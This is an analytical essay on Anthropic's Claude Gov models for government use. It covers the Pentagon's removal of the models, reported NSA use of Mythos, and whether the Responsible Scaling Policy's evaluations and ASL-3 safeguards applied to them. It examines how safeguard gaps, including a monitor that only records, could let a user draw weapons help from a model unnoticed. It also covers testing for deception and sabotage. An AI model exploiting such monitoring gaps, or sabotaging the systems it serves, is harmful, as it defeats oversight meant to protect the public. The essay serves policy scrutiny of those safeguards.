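The Department, the best-documented user of Claude Gov, has largely stopped using Anthropic's models for classified work. On March 5, 2026, its chief information officer ordered all parts of the Department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, or by about September 1. Until then, Claude had reportedly been the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems.

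The removal took slightly longer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved. The military's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, had switched months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was in charge of the switch, so he had a strong reason to praise the replacements, and he gave no figures to support the comparison.

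Two weeks later, a D.C. Circuit ruling let the removal continue (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on November 10 (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was never as complete as the February announcements suggested. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On November 20, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply chain work and the tasks that Anthropic prohibits, but he didn't say that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether.

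### Mythos and the National Security Agency

One probable reason for his careful wording is Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model for cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model for defensive work, and it briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use it. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the company limited access to around 40 organizations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous to release more widely.

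The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and is part of the Department of War, was reportedly using Mythos, though Axios could not establish how. Most of the other organizations with the model were scanning their own systems for weaknesses. In May, Michael explained to CNBC why the government would accept a blacklisted company's model. He said Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and patch vulnerabilities, and that the government as a whole was handling it.

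In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The report also said that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's headline says Mythos is reportedly powering operations against China and Iran, but the article says only that the model could be used to break into networks there. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in any active operation.

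"Adapt" could mean that the engineers fine-tuned Mythos on the NSA's material, which would have produced something very like a new Claude Gov model. It could also mean that they only wrote instructions for Mythos and connected it to the agency's tools, which would leave the weights unchanged. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA is known to have said which.

The report also suggests that Anthropic may still learn about a model's use after handing it over. Engineers inside an agency can learn how its staff use the model, at least as far as the agency allows. That is compatible with the August 2026 order, which describes what Anthropic can do to models deployed on the Department's systems. Having a few people with clearances work alongside the users doesn't give the company a remote connection to the models or a way to switch them off, but those people could tell Anthropic what the next model should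 do differently.

Anthropic has much more control over models that customers reach through its own service, as events that same month showed. On June 12, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, after the government told it to suspend access by foreign nationals. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 two weeks later to a set of American organizations, reportedly more than 100, including government agencies. Anthropic could not have cut off access to a static copy of Claude Gov on a classified network. It is not known whether the NSA's version of Mythos kept running during those two weeks.

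In September, Teresa Carlson promised Mythos and Opus on classified systems, but FedScoop gives no date or customer. She also said some organizations were not yet ready for the models' full capabilities and recommended that they start slowly.

The latest release is for unclassified work. On November 30, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for cyber defense in Amazon's government cloud, where Mythos had not been available before. Approved customers can use it with material subject to ITAR, the U.S. export rules for military technology.

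Agencies apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, which can make the service more permissive without changing the model's weights. This would achieve little with Claude Gov, because its only known real-time safeguard is a monitor that cannot block answers. If Claude Gov declines a legitimate request, the refusal comes from its training.

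## Did the RSP require evaluations of Claude Gov, and were they done?

Until February 2026, the RSP most likely required Anthropic to give each new Claude Gov model at least a brief assessment. It required the full set of dangerous-capability tests only if the model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. The rewritten policy covers "publicly deployed" models, which may exclude Claude Gov. Anthropic says it tested Claude Gov as rigorously as its other models, but it hasn't said which tests it ran, so outsiders can't tell whether the testing met the requirements of either version.

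### Does the policy cover custom models?

Version 2.0 of the RSP, reproduced in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, was in force when the Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025. In it, Anthropic says that "all of our models" must meet the ASL-2 standards and promises to "routinely test models" for dangerous capabilities. Both phrases also appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect at the end of March, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied when Anthropic announced Claude Gov.

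The glossary of RSP version 2.2 defines neither "model" nor "deployment". Claude Gov is several models in the ordinary sense of the word, since each has its own weights and Anthropic introduced them as "a custom set of Claude Gov models". The agencies that use them also fit the policy's description of external users, "our users and customers". Running the models on someone else's network makes little difference, because the policy's ASL-3 rules explicitly extend to models in a partner's environment.

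These versions of the RSP don't exempt government customers or custom models. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic says that for "limited deployments", where a model isn't released to the public, it will probably share evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing them. The footnote concerns disclosure, but it implies that Anthropic will have evaluation details to share even when it deploys a model to only a few customers.

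Under the ASL-2 rules, when customers fine-tune Claude through one of Anthropic's products, Anthropic filters their data and runs an automated check that the model's harmlessness training has not degraded. It can switch these protections off only in a very limited number of "extremely low risk" cases. This rule covers customers' fine-tuning, so it probably doesn't apply when Anthropic trains a model itself. If it did, Claude Gov would be hard to reconcile with it, because Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less.

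Anthropic decides how to interpret its own policy. The policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees compliance, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and interprets its meaning. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of this officer or the chief executive and aims to clarify it in the next update. Anthropic has updated the policy several times since the Department began using Claude Gov, but the change log lists no clarification about custom models.

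### What triggers a full assessment?

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 have the same procedure. Anthropic starts with a *preliminary assessment*, which compares a model with the last one that went through a *comprehensive assessment*. It must carry out a new comprehensive assessment if either of two things is true:

- The model performs much better on automated tests in risky areas, by an amount equal to at least four times the "Effective Compute".
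- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model have accumulated.

Effective Compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with three times the training compute, the increase is threefold. This rule requires a full assessment after a fourfold increase, but not after a threefold one. The measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

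The fourfold rule is a poor fit for a model like Claude Gov. Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later fine-tuning usually needs far less computing power, so it could improve a model at one specialized task without showing up in this measure.

The six-month rule is meant to catch such improvements. Anthropic counts calendar time since its last comprehensive assessment, not time spent fine-tuning, because it had no better way to measure how much these improvements add up to. A Claude Gov model finished eight months after that assessment would need a new one, even if the fine-tuning had taken only a week. If Anthropic had finished the model after two months, the rule would not require a new assessment, however much the fine-tuning had changed the model.

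Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in version 2.0 of the RSP, arguing that the shorter deadline had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over quality.

The comparison is with the last model that Anthropic fully assessed, not necessarily the model that Claude Gov is based on. If Anthropic had just assessed a large Opus model, it could find that a Claude Gov model based on the mid-sized Sonnet was less capable than that Opus model. This comparison makes sense for general ability but works less well for a specialized model, which could be worse than Opus overall and still better at one dangerous task.

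The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a comprehensive assessment even if neither trigger is met. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary" for a model that is not notably more capable.

The rules also apply to existing models "as needed". Users of Claude Gov on a classified network may find better prompts or connect it to better tools, and the policy counts both as ways of getting more out of a model. A model that the Department had used since March 2025 could therefore have been due for another evaluation by that autumn. Anthropic could have done this without access to the Department's systems if it had kept its own copy of the weights.

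The ASL-2 limit on the 2024 usage-policy exceptions gave Anthropic another reason to assess Claude Gov. To know whether a model qualified, Anthropic had to decide whether ASL-2 safeguards were enough for it, and a capability assessment helps Anthropic make that decision.

### Can Claude Gov inherit its base model's assessment?

For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic must work out who might misuse the model and how, run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the dangerous skills, show that a realistic attacker couldn't get those skills out of it, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. It then writes a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and share it with the board.

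Repeating the full assessment for every small variant would be wasteful, and several parts of the policy suggest that Anthropic doesn't have to. The triggers depend on how capable a model is, so a new name or customer alone is not enough. Anthropic also says that its assessments should include outside evaluations of its models "(or similar models)", so evidence about one model can count toward another.

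Anthropic leaves a safety margin for later fine-tuning. It has to show that a model is unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless there are surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques for improving a finished model. The margin accounts for someone modifying the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or stealing it and training it further. A base model that would stay below the threshold after a thief fine-tuned it for months would probably also stay below it after Anthropic fine-tuned it for an intelligence agency.

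However, the margin may not cover Claude Gov's training. It accounts only for "widely accessible" techniques, which Anthropic defines as those available to a moderately resourced group, excluding any that use confidential information. Training on classified files, or on examples that only an intelligence agency could provide, would go beyond what the margin was designed to cover. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what data it used to train Claude Gov. It also acknowledges in the policy that the effects of later modification are very hard to estimate.

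There are other reasons to think Claude Gov needed its own assessment. Anthropic promises preliminary assessments of "new and existing models", and a model with new weights that goes to outside users should count as new. Limited access to Claude Gov isn't a good reason to skip the tests either. The policy requires Anthropic to assume that jailbreaks and the theft of model weights are possible, so a capability test measures what the model could do for anyone who obtains it.

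On balance, the RSP appears to have required Anthropic to run a preliminary assessment of each Claude Gov model, or at least to make a reasoned decision that one was unnecessary. Anthropic could then rely on the base model's comprehensive assessment if that assessment was recent and the new training added little ability. The policy didn't clearly require a full set of tests for every Claude Gov model, though running them would have been prudent.

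### Which test results carry over?

A model that refuses less usually doesn't need new tests for dangerous abilities, because Anthropic's capability tests are already supposed to prevent refusals from affecting the results. In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promises to test models "without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training)", since refusals can hide a model's abilities. At a minimum, it fine-tunes the test version to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

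Suppose an ordinary model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions about making a weapon but refuses to answer half of those 60. A tester will count 30 correct answers from that model and 60 from a version trained not to refuse. If Claude Gov can answer the same 60 questions and refuses one time in ten, it will give 54 correct answers. The test result of 60 therefore already covers Claude Gov, and so does a safety decision based on it.

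Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI systems. Anthropic gave them "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are trained to help without the usual training to avoid harm. This let the testers measure capabilities more precisely.

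The argument works only if testers get close to the model's real limits, which they don't always do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. But if a test draws out only 45 of the 60 answers a model knows, a Claude Gov model that gives 54 would exceed the tested level.

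Tests of a model's behavior are different, because Anthropic set out to change that behavior. A base model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a model trained to refuse less will refuse. This may be true even on subjects the training didn't cover, because fine-tuning can change behavior there too. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that fine-tuning can probably bypass or remove safeguards easily.

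The same caution applies to *alignment* tests, which look for tendencies such as deceiving users or pursuing the model's own goals. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a developer can argue that a model won't commit serious sabotage by showing either that it lacks the *ability* to do so unnoticed or that it lacks the *propensity*, or inclination, to do so. Evidence about ability mostly carries over to a fine-tuned variant, but evidence about propensity might not, because further training can change a model's tendencies without making it more capable.

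Anthropic's tests of its commercial models from 2025 and 2026 cover both ability and propensity. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 assess whether the models could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals, which depend on propensity as well as ability. The British and American testers tested safeguards by attacking the classifiers that protect models such as Opus 4 and 4.1. It is not known whether any Claude Gov model is based on any of these models.

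| Kind of test | What it examines | Would the base model's result apply to Claude Gov? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with refusals removed | Ability | Mostly, unless the further training added relevant knowledge |
| Automating AI research | Ability | Mostly |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | Ability | Less certain, because Anthropic improved Claude Gov's grasp of cybersecurity data |
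| Refusing harmful requests | Behavior | No, because Anthropic changed this on purpose |
| Tendency to deceive or sabotage | Behavior | Uncertain without a new test |
| Jailbreaking the classifiers | Outside safeguards | No, because Claude Gov's only known monitor can't block anything |

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the RSP require very little testing of a model's behavior. The capability assessments measure what a model can do, and Anthropic has to make a formal case about misaligned goals only for a model that can automate research. Anthropic could therefore have complied with the capability rules in 2025 without testing Claude Gov's alignment.

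### Could the government training add dangerous abilities?

The weapons example assumed that Claude Gov can correctly answer only the questions its base model can. If further training raised the number of questions it can answer correctly from 60 to 80, it would give 72 correct answers even if it still refused one time in ten. That is more than the version without refusals gave, so the base model's test would no longer cover Claude Gov.

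This could happen because the minimum fine-tuning Anthropic does before a capability test makes the test version follow instructions, use tools and stop refusing. It doesn't teach the model a new subject, whereas Anthropic says Claude Gov's training added to what the models can do.

The improvement in handling cybersecurity data is the most relevant. Anthropic describes it as help with intelligence analysis. That work requires recognizing how an intruder got into a network, and a model that has learned to do this from many examples has also learned something about how to break in, even though the work sounds defensive. The effect may be small, because reading the traces of an attack is easier than finding a new vulnerability, and the base models had presumably learned a good deal about hacking already.

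Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the RSP set no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so even a large gain in hacking ability would not have moved Claude Gov to a higher safety level. Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and promised "either pre- or post-deployment testing", so a model could go to a customer before Anthropic had tested its cyber skills. Later testing would have been of limited use for Claude Gov, since Anthropic can't alter or withdraw a copy after delivery. Cyber operations had the weakest testing rule, and by January 2026 the Department's terms allowed offensive ones.

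Training on intelligence material could also affect whether a model reaches the thresholds that do exist. Reports on foreign weapons programs may contain technical details missing from public sources, and a model trained on enough of them might give better help with a chemical or nuclear weapon than its base model could. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained Claude Gov on such reports, and learning to summarize them wouldn't necessarily teach a model how to build a weapon. But the possibility is a specific reason to repeat the weapons tests after the further training.

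New tests also become more important as the base models improve, because even a small gain could push a model over a threshold it is already near. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. A Claude Gov model based on a system like that would have a smaller margin below the threshold than the models of early 2025.

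### What changed in February 2026?

Version 3.0 replaced the earlier system of triggers and safety levels with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. According to Anthropic, a report must cover "all publicly deployed models", as well as models Anthropic uses internally if they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Claude Gov doesn't clearly fit either group. It is hard to call it publicly deployed, since only people who work in classified environments can use it. Those people work for the government and its contractors, so it isn't an internal model either. Anthropic may add other models to a report voluntarily. Its change log describes the reports more broadly as covering "all our deployed models", which would include Claude Gov. But the policy itself should carry more weight than a one-sentence summary, so Anthropic could probably leave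 Claude Gov out without breaking the policy.

Anthropic probably didn't intend this result. The policy covers an internal model when the public models don't fully represent its risks. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a model that refuses less, has weaker outside safeguards and goes to users whom Anthropic can't observe. The drafters were most likely thinking about models for sale and models inside the company, and overlooked a model that goes to a few outsiders.

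Anthropic could also argue that its report on a public Sonnet model covers the government version. It says in a footnote to its industry-wide recommendations that a developer might write one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. This repeats the inheritance argument and has the same weakness, because Claude Gov behaves differently and is used in a different setting, even if its abilities are similar.

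*Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of version 3.0, describes the trigger for an additional Risk Report between regular ones as a new model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. By that description, a drop in refusals alone would not trigger one.

| Version | In force from | When a new assessment is due | What it means for Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
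| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Fourfold Effective Compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Covers "all of our models" |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Same | Same coverage, with more detailed capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Same | Same coverage; the only change concerns security against insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | Covers public models and some internal ones |
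| 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2 to July 8, 2026 | Regular Risk Reports continue; 3.3 refines the rules for updates in between | Change log lists no change in which models a report must cover |

Outside reviewers would not necessarily notice if Claude Gov were missing from the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the policy requires independent review only when Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, has also been able to ask for a review.

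Anthropic mentions government use in version 3.0, in a passage on AI systems that could commit sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. It expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, but says it may apply "down the line" to systems "deployed within government". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains the passage.

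By the time Anthropic wrote this, the Department had been using Claude Gov for almost a year, and a source there told reporters that removing Claude would be an "enormous pain", which suggests considerable reliance. The description also requires some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, which this doesn't show. Still, if government systems are among the places where sabotage would do the most damage, the models that run on them should be tested separately for alignment.

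### "The same rigorous safety testing"

The main evidence on whether Anthropic did the tests is its June 2025 announcement, where it says the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Because the statement is in the past tense and refers to the Claude Gov models themselves, it most naturally means that Anthropic put those models through its usual tests before delivery.

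But "the same" leaves unclear which tests Anthropic ran, because the RSP required a comprehensive assessment only for models that were notably more capable than their predecessors. Other models needed only the preliminary assessment. If Anthropic ran only that assessment on Claude Gov, it could say with some justification that it had followed the same procedure as for any other model. The sentence could also mean that Claude Gov's base model went through the usual tests, although that would stretch the wording.

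"Safety testing" also covers more than the RSP's evaluations. It could include tests of refusals, bias or accuracy, none of which would show that a model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic doesn't mention the RSP, name a test or give a safety level for the models in the announcement.

In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic dropped the comparison with other Claude models and said only that Claude Gov models "undergo rigorous safety testing consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI". The change may only reflect a lawyer's caution, and the complaint cites the 2025 announcement in the same paragraph. But the later sentence would be true of almost any serious testing, so it adds little support to the earlier claim.

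According to the complaint, Anthropic has never tested Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, but the RSP doesn't require such tests. The August 2026 order quotes a January 2026 email in which Dario Amodei told the Department that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. That suggests Anthropic had studied the models' behavior, but he may have been talking about Claude in general rather than Claude Gov.

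Anthropic has sometimes disclosed its own lapses under the policy. In 2024, for example, it reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late. Its change log lists no missed evaluation of Claude Gov, which is mild evidence that the company complied. However, Anthropic would also have had no lapse to report if it believed an earlier assessment covered Claude Gov.

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer with the right clearances could have settled the question by asking for Claude Gov's preliminary assessment. No published review is known to have done so.

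Anthropic probably tested the Claude Gov models in some way. It had the staff and procedures to do so, and making a false statement about safety to national security customers would have been a serious risk. It is much less clear whether Anthropic repeated the tests for weapons and cyber abilities after the further training. The public evidence fits either a full assessment of each model or a quick comparison that led to no further tests.

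### What do the government's own tests show?

Cloud providers and the Department also test each new model before it is used. According to the August 2026 order, the evaluators give the model prompts that resemble its real work and compare its answers with those from other models and people.

Tests like these can show whether a model is accurate and useful for a particular job, and they may also reveal hidden biases or security flaws. They use Claude Gov itself instead of its base model, so the evaluators don't depend on Anthropic's description of what it changed.

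The Department's evaluations are less useful for assessing the risks in the RSP. To find out whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, an evaluator has to ask it for that help, and an intelligence analyst's ordinary work doesn't include such requests. The Department also wants a model that does what its staff ask, so its evaluators might mark a refusal as a failure. The Department may have run separate tests for weapons risks, which it would have good reason to keep secret, but the order doesn't describe any.

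The Department's approval also could not replace Anthropic's decision. Under the earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic should consider the findings of partner organizations "when available", but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the judgment about capability thresholds. Anthropic doesn't supervise the Department's evaluation, so it could not have considered a worrying result that the Department didn't pass on.

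The work with the British and American testing bodies is closer to what the RSP requires, since it included versions without refusals and tests of capabilities. But Anthropic doesn't mention Claude Gov in its account of that work, so the results could support a decision about Claude Gov only through the inheritance argument.

The remaining test predates Claude Gov. In its complaint, Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The department oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so the evaluation may have concerned nuclear risks, but Anthropic doesn't state the model, subject or result. Anthropic is the only source for this claim, which it made to show that the government had trusted the company.

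The 2024 evaluation shows that Anthropic and the government could arrange a test under Top Secret conditions before the first Claude Gov model was in use, although it can't show what a model delivered in March 2025 was able to do, particularly after further training. Government experts on nuclear weapons could have checked whether Claude Gov's training had made it more helpful to someone trying to build one, without revealing classified details to the public. If nobody ran that test, secrecy alone is not a good explanation.

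## Did the ASL-3 safeguards apply to Claude Gov?

ASL-3 could not have covered the first Claude Gov model, because the Department of War began using it in March 2025 and Anthropic put no model under ASL-3 until that May. A later Claude Gov model would have needed ASL-3 if Anthropic couldn't show that it was safely below the threshold for helping amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. The company hasn't said whether any model did. If one did, the safeguards in the August 2026 order fall short of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic could still have complied by relying on the government's own controls, but only if it had shown they worked as well as the safeguards they replaced.

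### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

The threshold that led to ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP says a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Anthropic compares this with what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model at this threshold needs both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard.

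Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare the stricter safeguards for its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

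Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as what it called a precaution, which it might later withdraw. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required this precaution, because Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently below it. A Claude Gov model based on Opus 4 would therefore have needed ASL-3 for as long as the doubt lasted.

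Anthropic released the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time. Sonnet 4 had improved less on the weapons tests, and Anthropic says in the system card for both models that it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. A new Claude model could therefore fall under either tier after May 2025.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the new deployment safeguards were aimed only at problems related to CBRN weapons, and at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Even a Claude Gov model with every ASL-3 safeguard could therefore have helped with surveillance or offensive cyber operations. The rest of this comparison covers only the danger that someone with access to Claude Gov uses it to build a weapon capable of mass casualties.

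### What the Deployment Standard requires

The overall aim of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. Anthropic sets seven criteria for this in version 2.2:

1. Threat modeling. Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has worked out how someone could misuse the model catastrophically.
2. Defense in depth. It builds a series of safeguards, each designed to catch attempts that got past the one before.
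3. Red-teaming. Testers attack the safeguards, and the results show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help from any "generally accessible" system.
4. Rapid remediation. Anthropic shows that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches promptly.
5. Monitoring. It decides in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and reviews the system regularly.
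6. Trusted users. It sets criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and demonstrates that other controls will provide "equivalent levels of assurance".
7. Third-party environments. It documents how its models will meet all of these criteria on a partner's systems, even if those systems have different safeguards.

These criteria leave room for interpretation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, but not safeguards that are 100% effective. Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so it is mainly concerned with *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most questions in a field.

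For Opus 4, Anthropic relied mostly on real-time classifiers. In a public challenge with an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic also runs slower checks on past conversations, pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks and stolen credentials on public forums and black markets.

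When Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it generates many variations on it and trains a new classifier to recognize them. In one test, this lowered the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The method requires Anthropic to see attacks and replace the classifier, neither of which it can do with Claude Gov.

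None of the seven criteria mentions classifiers by name, so a model could meet the standard without them, but Anthropic would need another safeguard that does the same job.

### Which Claude Gov models could ASL-3 cover?

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it had deployed all its earlier models under ASL-2. That appears to include custom models, in which case the Claude Gov model of March 2025 was an ASL-2 model.

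Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, the month after Opus 4 came out. Agencies were already using Claude Gov by then, so the announced models may not have been based on Opus 4. Any Claude Gov model that Anthropic delivered between May 2025 and February 24, 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten policy, could have needed ASL-3 under the seven criteria, depending on how capable the model was.

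The little evidence about the base models suggests that Claude Gov fell under ASL-2. If the LessWrong summary is right that Anthropic fine-tuned a Sonnet model, it could have used Sonnet 4 in mid-2025 and stayed within ASL-2, provided the further training hadn't brought the model closer to the weapons threshold. In September 2026, Teresa Carlson said Opus was still to come to classified systems, which suggests that agencies had been using smaller models there.

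This evidence is weak because a later Sonnet could have been more capable than Opus 4. Carlson may also have been talking about ordinary Opus models, in which case her remark wouldn't rule out an earlier custom Opus model.

The Department's praise for the model is weak evidence either way. Anthropic notes in its March 2026 complaint that the Department had called Claude's capabilities "exquisite". The Department evidently had a strong model, but an official comparing it with weaker alternatives could have described a good Sonnet model the same way.

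Even at ASL-2, Claude Gov would have been subject to monitoring rules. The ASL-2 Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to train models to refuse harmful requests, to use automated "detection and enforcement", and to enforce a Usage Policy that restricts at least catastrophic uses. Claude Gov's monitor does some detection, since it gives prompts a risk score. It is less clear how Anthropic could enforce anything when it can't see the scores or the prompts.

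Anthropic could answer that the standard doesn't specify who has to do the enforcing, so the Department or its contractors could do it. But the August 2026 order doesn't specify who, if anyone, reads the scores. The weak monitor is therefore also a potential problem under the baseline rules, which applied to Claude Gov from the beginning.

### How does Claude Gov compare with the standard?

The table covers a hypothetical Claude Gov model that needed ASL-3 while version 2.2 was in force. The last column shows whether Anthropic's own safeguards met the criterion.

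| Criterion | Commercial Opus 4, according to Anthropic | Claude Gov, according to the August 2026 order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Anthropic consulted weapons experts and kept the details internal | No information | Unknown |
| Defense in depth | Trained refusals, classifiers that block, and later checks | Training, a monitor that can't block, and contract terms | Unmet |
| Red-teaming | A public challenge, rewards for jailbreaks, and internal and outside testers | The Department and cloud providers test the model's security and behavior; no word on attempts to get weapons information | Unknown |
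| Rapid remediation | New classifiers within hours or days | Anthropic can't see prompts or change a deployed model | Unmet |
| Monitoring | Checks on past conversations, and outside threat intelligence | Anthropic can't see the risk scores | Unmet |
| Trusted users | Vetted organizations can get targeted exemptions, with ongoing monitoring | No mention of the provision | Unknown |
| Third-party environments | The same classifiers in every environment, with the full documentation kept internal | The model runs on partners' platforms; no word on documentation | Unknown |

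None of the seven items is clearly met. If the government's controls also count, the status of the three unmet items is unknown, because the order doesn't describe how the Department monitors its own users.

The red-teaming criterion may not apply. It covers "generally accessible" systems, and Anthropic says in the change log for version 2.0 that deployments to sufficiently trusted users instead require "a combination of access controls and monitoring". This makes the missing monitoring more serious, because monitoring is one of the two measures Anthropic said would replace red-teaming.

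Suppose a user with access to Claude Gov asks it dozens of questions about a dangerous pathogen over several weeks. The monitor gives the prompts high scores but doesn't stop any answers. The model declines some of the questions because of its training and answers others. Anthropic never learns that anything unusual has happened. No one intervenes unless someone in the government or at a contractor looks at the scores, recognizes the pattern and has the authority to act.

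If Opus 4's output classifiers temporarily fail and the model answers harmful questions as a result, Anthropic considers that somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available. It expects such failures to be rare, whereas Claude Gov normally runs without blocking.

The closed network doesn't fully explain why the monitor only records. The monitor can score prompts without sending anything to Anthropic, so Anthropic could presumably have supplied a classifier that blocks answers in the same way. Anthropic couldn't have retrained it against new jailbreaks, but even an outdated classifier would stop many requests. Anthropic or its customers therefore probably chose a monitor that only records. An obvious reason to want one is that analysts who track foreign biological weapons programs need to ask about the subjects that the classifiers block.

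In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic says its real-time classifiers are "consistent across environments" and that offline monitoring and rapid response operate in all of them, with some technical differences. This would be false if any Claude Gov model was under ASL-3, but it could be true if Anthropic regarded every Claude Gov model at the time as ASL-2. The report is therefore another small piece of evidence that Anthropic regarded them all as ASL-2.

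### Could vetted users and closed networks be enough?

The best defense of Claude Gov's safeguards is the provision that lets Anthropic give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic's examples of such controls are user vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging, and incident response procedures. A national security agency would normally have most of these. It investigates the people it clears for classified work, restricts who can reach its networks, and can punish those who misuse them far more severely than Anthropic can.

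The idea also predates Claude Gov. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic described tiered access, in which vetting would be a "compensating control" for partners who needed different safeguards. It planned to judge partners by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their use of the model was. An agency that works to stop biological attacks would do well on both criteria.

The defense is fairly strong on substance. The ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop an amateur from finding a jailbreak online and using it on a public chatbot, whereas only cleared staff can access Claude Gov.

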